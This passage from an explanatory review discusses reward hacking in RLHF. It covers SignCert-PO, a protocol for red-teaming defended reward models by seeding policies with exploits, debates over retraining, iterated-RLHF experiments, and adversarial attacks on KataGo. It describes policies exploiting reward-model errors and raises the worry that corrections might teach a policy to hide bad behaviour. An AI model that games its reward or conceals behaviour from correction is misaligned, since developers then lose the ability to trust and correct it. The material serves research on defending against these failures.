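Ono and colleagues instead certify how much the reward head's weights w would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. In a version of GRPO, the advantage is the response's score minus the average score of the responses to the same prompt, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

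With h_j as the representation of response j and h̄ as the group's average, the advantage is A_j = w · (h_j − h̄). If the weights change by a vector of length τ, the advantage changes by at most τ · ‖h_j − h̄‖. The sign is therefore safe as long as τ is less than

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The SignCert-PO training method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where Δ_j is the response's certified radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is 2 units from the group average and the other is 10, so their certified radii are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response's advantage is multiplied by 0.6 and the second's by −1. Training therefore makes the second response less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average.

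The same rule applies to low scores. If an unusual response has an advantage of −0.5 and a radius of 0.05, its advantage becomes +0.5, so training makes the response more likely. This seems undesirable, because many unusual responses with low scores are bad.

SignCert-PO isn't a reward model, so the only way to test it is to train policies with it. Ono and colleagues trained several models on two tasks, usually with three random seeds. On summarisation with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against human summaries rose from 21.0% to 60.0%. With larger policies the difference was small, and one did slightly worse than with ordinary training (66.0% compared with 66.9%). On general instructions, both policies got worse with ordinary training and better with SignCert-PO.

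SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold reward. Developers have no gold reward during real training, so the reported results may be better than they would get in practice.

The certificate covers only small errors in the reward head. Ono and colleagues tested it with random changes to the whole reward model and to the input embeddings, and found rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 between the radius and how often the sign stayed the same. The radius therefore gives some information about other errors, but doesn't guarantee protection against them.

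A large radius also does not show that a response is good. The radius Δ_j is the length of w times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and h_j − h̄. It is largest when almost everything distinctive about a response raises its score, which is true of both an excellent answer and an exploit that a policy has refined over thousands of updates.

### How to test a defended reward model

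The table lists the attacks that each defence has faced and an obvious attack that is missing from the main experiments.

| Defence | Attacks it faced | New policy trained against it? | Missing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Best-of-n and trained policies | Yes | A policy rewarded for finding errors that all members share |
| Auditor | A Hacker during development, then PPO | Yes | A new Hacker against the frozen Auditor |
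| Reward-head edit | Fixed pairs of responses | No | Any trained policy |
| Pessimistic reward | Best-of-64 during development, then PPO | Yes | Policies with other starting points |
| SignCert-PO | Policies trained with the method | Yes | Policies that start with known exploits |

A more demanding test would follow these steps:

1. Freeze everything that affects the reward, including detectors, ensemble weights and any rescaling of scores. If the defence changes how the policy trains, as SignCert-PO does, freeze its settings too, and choose them without using the gold reward that will judge the result.
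2. Train new policies from several starting models, ideally from different developers. Vary the length of training and use several KL penalties, including none. Check the proxy scores for the warning signs of a failed search.
3. Start some policies with known exploits, by fine-tuning them until about 1% of their responses contain one.
4. Train at least one policy to look for errors directly, by rewarding responses that the defended model scores highly and another judge scores poorly.
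5. Judge the results with a gold reward that played no part in building the defence or in training the policies. Have people check a sample.
6. Report the worst result as well as the average.

The third step tests whether a policy doesn't use an exploit because it never tries it or because training discourages it. If the exploit begins at one response in a million, the policy may never write it. At 1%, a batch of 512 responses contains about five examples, and the developer can see within a few updates whether training makes them more or less common. The KL penalty should still compare the policy with the original reference policy. Otherwise, the policy would receive almost no penalty for using the seeded exploit.

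The second step uses ordinary policies to show what is likely to happen in training, and the fourth uses a policy rewarded for finding errors to show what errors exist. A defence that fails only in the fourth step may be good enough for a short training run with a strong KL penalty, but its developer should expect trouble if the run is longer or the penalty is weaker.

The worst of many noisy measurements is partly due to bad luck. If a judge compares 200 pairs for each policy, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the lowest of ten equally good policies would appear about 5 points worse than it is. The developer should therefore test the worst policy again on new prompts and report the second measurement.

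Researchers should put an undefended reward model through the same runs, and choose its KL penalty and stopping point as carefully as the defence's settings. In Xu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, removing the KL penalty made the pessimistic reward model look almost six times as good as the ordinary one. With the penalty restored for the ordinary model, the difference was 0.6 percentage points.

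## Whether retraining and larger models close the gap

A classifier's developer usually has to commit to a defence before attackers adapt to it, but a developer running RLHF can respond while the policy is learning to exploit the reward model. They can read the policy's responses, ask people to relabel those with suspiciously high scores, retrain the reward model, restore an earlier copy of the policy, or stop training.

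Users of a classifier interact with it directly, but users of a chatbot interact with the policy, and the reward model usually stays with the developer. When it does, an error in the reward model causes harm only if the policy learns to exploit it and the developer doesn't correct the policy before release. Attacks on a frozen reward model may therefore make RLHF look more fragile than it is.

### The case for retraining, and the reply

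One reader of Gleave's essay used this difference to object that RLHF only needs a reward model that is right on average about what the current policy writes, not one that is right about every possible response. Each batch of human judgments corrects the latest exploits and lets the developer optimise a little further. Poor robustness just means the developer needs more judgments, and larger models seemed to need fewer. The reader also thought any remaining errors would make the product worse without making it dangerous, so companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

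Gleave agreed that this could work in principle but doubted that developers could afford enough human judgments. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 flaws. About ten rounds of retraining are enough if each round removes half of the remaining flaws, but 1,000 are needed if each removes only the flaw that people have just labelled. In that case, the developer might as well have people score the policy's responses directly. Gleave saw no reason why retraining in RLHF should generalise better than explicit adversarial training, which had left other models vulnerable.

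Speed also matters. Suppose an exploit starts at one response in a million and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1. It reaches 1% of responses after about 97 updates and 50% after another 48. If people read 100 random responses per update, the developer can expect to see one example per update at the 1% mark, and then has 48 updates to label it, retrain the reward model and resume training. Reading only the highest-scoring response in each batch of 512 would take less work and give about 65 updates of warning, if the exploit outscores every other response.

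On tasks where the policy must outperform people, Gleave expected policies to find exploits in the reward model faster than developers could fix them. Such tasks need much more reinforcement learning, while human judgments remain slow and expensive to collect. He also worried that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour might not unlearn it, and that later corrections might teach it to hide the behaviour instead.

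Retraining can't fix an exploit that people approve of. Gao and colleagues mention an early example, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If judges prefer an exploit to equally scored alternatives 60% of the time, training with the Bradley-Terry loss raises its score above theirs by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy would then increase the exploit's share from one response in 10,000 to about a quarter. If judges preferred it only 40% of the time, the optimal policy would almost eliminate it. The reader accepted that RLHF needs people who are hard to fool, but considered this a separate problem.

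Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the case for retraining a mathematical form. They study learned simulators, which policies exploit much as they exploit reward models, and look for the simulator M̂ that solves

min over M̂ of max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

where V_π(M) is the policy's value in the real world and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. In each round an adversary picks a policy and the simulator learns from that policy's real outcomes. Dann and colleagues prove that the average gap between the two values vanishes if the simulator's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is its total loss beyond that of the best single simulator in hindsight.

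The paper presents reward hacking in RLHF as another application, but its guarantee has two weaknesses in that setting. It assumes that the developer can observe true outcomes, and a misled judge can't supply them. It also covers only the average gap across rounds, whereas a developer releases one policy. A gap of ten points in one round and none in the other 999 averages 0.01 points.

### What repeated RLHF should gain

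Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence, and the developer replaces the reward model at k equal intervals. If the constants a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k) · ( a − b · log(d/k) ). Adding up k rounds gives

R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d + b · log k )

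Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, the predicted gains are as follows:

| Rounds | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 9.3 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 2.1 points, but going from four rounds to eight takes four more rounds of labelling. Retraining also leaves the term a · d unchanged, so it doesn't recover what the developer loses to random noise in the reward model. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became very short, and didn't test it on real retraining.

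### Four rounds in practice

Developers were retraining reward models before anyone had closely studied how this affects over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to Bai and colleagues' 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues had found their reward models unreliable at high scores, where they had little data, so they collected new comparisons from improved policies to add data in that range.

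Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of reward-model retraining, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. In each round, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, used the gold model to label the better one, and trained a new reward model on those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, and preventing over-optimisation depended almost entirely on the retrained reward models.

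In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at high KL under every method of combining the preference data, as long as the policy restarted from its original checkpoint. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

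The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Part of its advantage may come simply from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely outperformed chance, and Wolf and colleagues collected only 1,000 per round.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, yet it gave much better results at high KL. The difference was that its comparisons came from a policy that had already been trained. This supports the reader's claim that labels on the current policy's responses are especially useful.

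### Restoring the policy as well as the reward model

In the discussion of his essay, Gleave suggested restoring an earlier policy whenever the developer retrains the reward model. The policy would then train again on the corrected scores, without keeping what it had learned from the faulty ones. Wolf and colleagues tested a strong version of this by restarting from the original policy every round, and no other starting point did better.

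Continuing from the latest policy was much worse than restarting. With the same method of selecting preference data, restarted policies improved in every round. Continued policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

A corrected reward model can give an exploit a low score, but the policy learns what to write instead only from the alternatives it samples. Wolf and colleagues report that long training had reduced the variety of the continuing policy's responses, so good alternatives may have become as hard to find as rare exploits are at the start of training. This can explain the failure to recover even if the policy had not learned to hide anything.

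Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. Restarting also discards whatever real progress the policy had made.

Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that distances add up across rounds, as they would for a policy that continues training from one round to the next. The poor results for continuing policies don't refute the formula, because it divides a fixed distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. A developer who stopped each round before the gold reward peaked might be able to continue the same policy safely. Finding the peak requires fresh human judgments, since the proxy score keeps rising after it.

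These experiments used small models and labels that agreed with the gold reward by construction. They show that retraining can remove much of the over-optimisation when the judge is never wrong, but they do not test exploits that fool the judge.

### A longer contest in Go

The longest public contest between learned attackers and a retrained defender comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Gleave's essay drew on these experiments. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run its network on any position, but had no access to its weights or gradients, so it resembled a policy in training more than it resembled PGD.

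Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. Amateur players could beat the attacker, so it was winning by exploiting KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

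In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the retrained program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

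### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own retraining on hand-built positions, the number of which had more than doubled since May 2023. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and each new defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, to test whether the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches.

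| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, to December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
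| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, usually with a variation of the same attack, which relies on a ring of stones. People could hardly tell the variations apart and found them all easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each one separately. The only new kind of attack involved giving away stones, and it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

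In the nine-round defence, each defender soon learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games. It also kept beating earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. Wolf and colleagues' best method also kept old data. Keeping old data stopped old exploits from returning but didn't block new variations.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table stopped improving at a 4% win rate against an opponent searching 4,096 positions per move, while the original ring attacker had won almost every game at that setting. Wang and colleagues had already found that attackers needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against a retrained KataGo, and thought it plausible that much more retraining would make attacks require an impractical amount of compute.

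### What an attack costs

Tseng and colleagues mostly report the compute used for an attack as a share of the compute used to train the defender. That share was 6% for the attack that used a gift of stones, 26% for the ninth attacker and under 5% for the separately trained attacker. Fine-tuning the original ring attacker against the retrained KataGo took 8% of the compute used for the defence and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%.

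These shares understate how much compute attacking took relative to defending, because the defender's total includes all the compute it used to learn Go. Within the nine rounds, finding new exploits took 18 times as much compute as training them away.

In RLHF, training the policy already performs the search for exploits, and retraining a reward model takes fairly little compute. The scarce resources are human judgments, some of which are wrong, and the time needed to collect them. Go doesn't require human judgments, because the rules determine who won. KataGo's defenders therefore had an unlimited supply of correct labels, but their defences still failed to generalise from one cyclic attack to the next.

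Other differences from Go favour RLHF. Tseng and colleagues froze each defender for its final test and let an attacker train against it for a long time, as if it had been released. In RLHF, a developer can stop training the policy at any point, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from writing anything as strange as the attackers' play. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar change for Go, letting the defender keep updating while an attacker tries to learn an exploit.

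The Go results are therefore a poor guide to whether a closely supervised training run will end badly. They are more informative about a reward model that a developer hardens once and then uses to train many policies, since each new policy resembles a new attacker. They also suggest that a developer who labels one padded or flattering answer as bad should test the reward model on variations of that answer, because it may miss ones that people would recognise immediately.

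### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues held the policy and the amount of preference data constant, larger reward models produced a higher peak gold reward. In the reinforcement learning fits, the coefficient *a* was the same for every reward model size, while *b* changed smoothly with size. More preference comparisons also raised the gold reward, and larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

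Wolf and colleagues also found that their 160-million-parameter reward models consistently outperformed the 70-million-parameter ones. The difference was largest for methods that combined the reward models from all rounds by taking their average or lowest score. Both sizes are small by current standards, and neither study shows whether the improvement continues at the sizes developers use. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* adds that enlarging a reward model isn't always feasible, because it usually starts from a language model that someone has already trained at great expense.

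A developer can lose the benefit of a larger reward model by using it to justify a longer training run. If a = 1 and the larger model lowers b from 0.3 to 0.25, then under Gao and colleagues' formula the peak gain rises from 3.1 points at d = 10 to 5.0 points at d = 20. If the developer continues to d = 40, the gain falls to 3.1 points again. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for four times as many steps as the smaller reward model needed to reach its peak would cancel the whole benefit.

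### When the policy grows too

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy over-optimised no more than a smaller one, but it had less to gain from the reward model because its answers were better to begin with. The same gap between proxy and gold scores can therefore be a larger share of the larger policy's apparent gain. For example, if the proxy score rises by 1.5 points for a small policy and 1.0 for a large one, and 0.5 points of each rise are false, then a third of the small policy's apparent gain is false, compared with half of the large policy's.

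A larger policy may find exploits that a smaller one would never write, such as a subtle error in a long proof. Gao and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out. People would find such exploits harder to label, so retraining would correct them more slowly.

Scaling up lets the policy find more exploits if its training grows faster than the training needed to find each one. Suppose a reward model ten times as large makes each new exploit take five times as much training to find, while the policy's training run becomes ten times as long. The policy can then find twice as many exploits, even though the reward model is more robust by any fixed test. If each exploit took twenty times as much training to find, the policy would find half as many.

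Gao and colleagues point out that they kept the policy size fixed, whereas Bai and colleagues enlarged the policy and the reward model together. Neither design can separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. An experiment could do so by training every combination of several policy sizes and several reward model sizes, with the same initial number of human judgments for each. It would then retrain the reward model at regular intervals and record how many fresh judgments each combination needed to keep the gold reward from falling. If that number rose as both models grew, retraining would become harder to sustain with scale, as Gleave feared. If it fell, the reader's optimism would be justified, at least for exploits that people can recognise.
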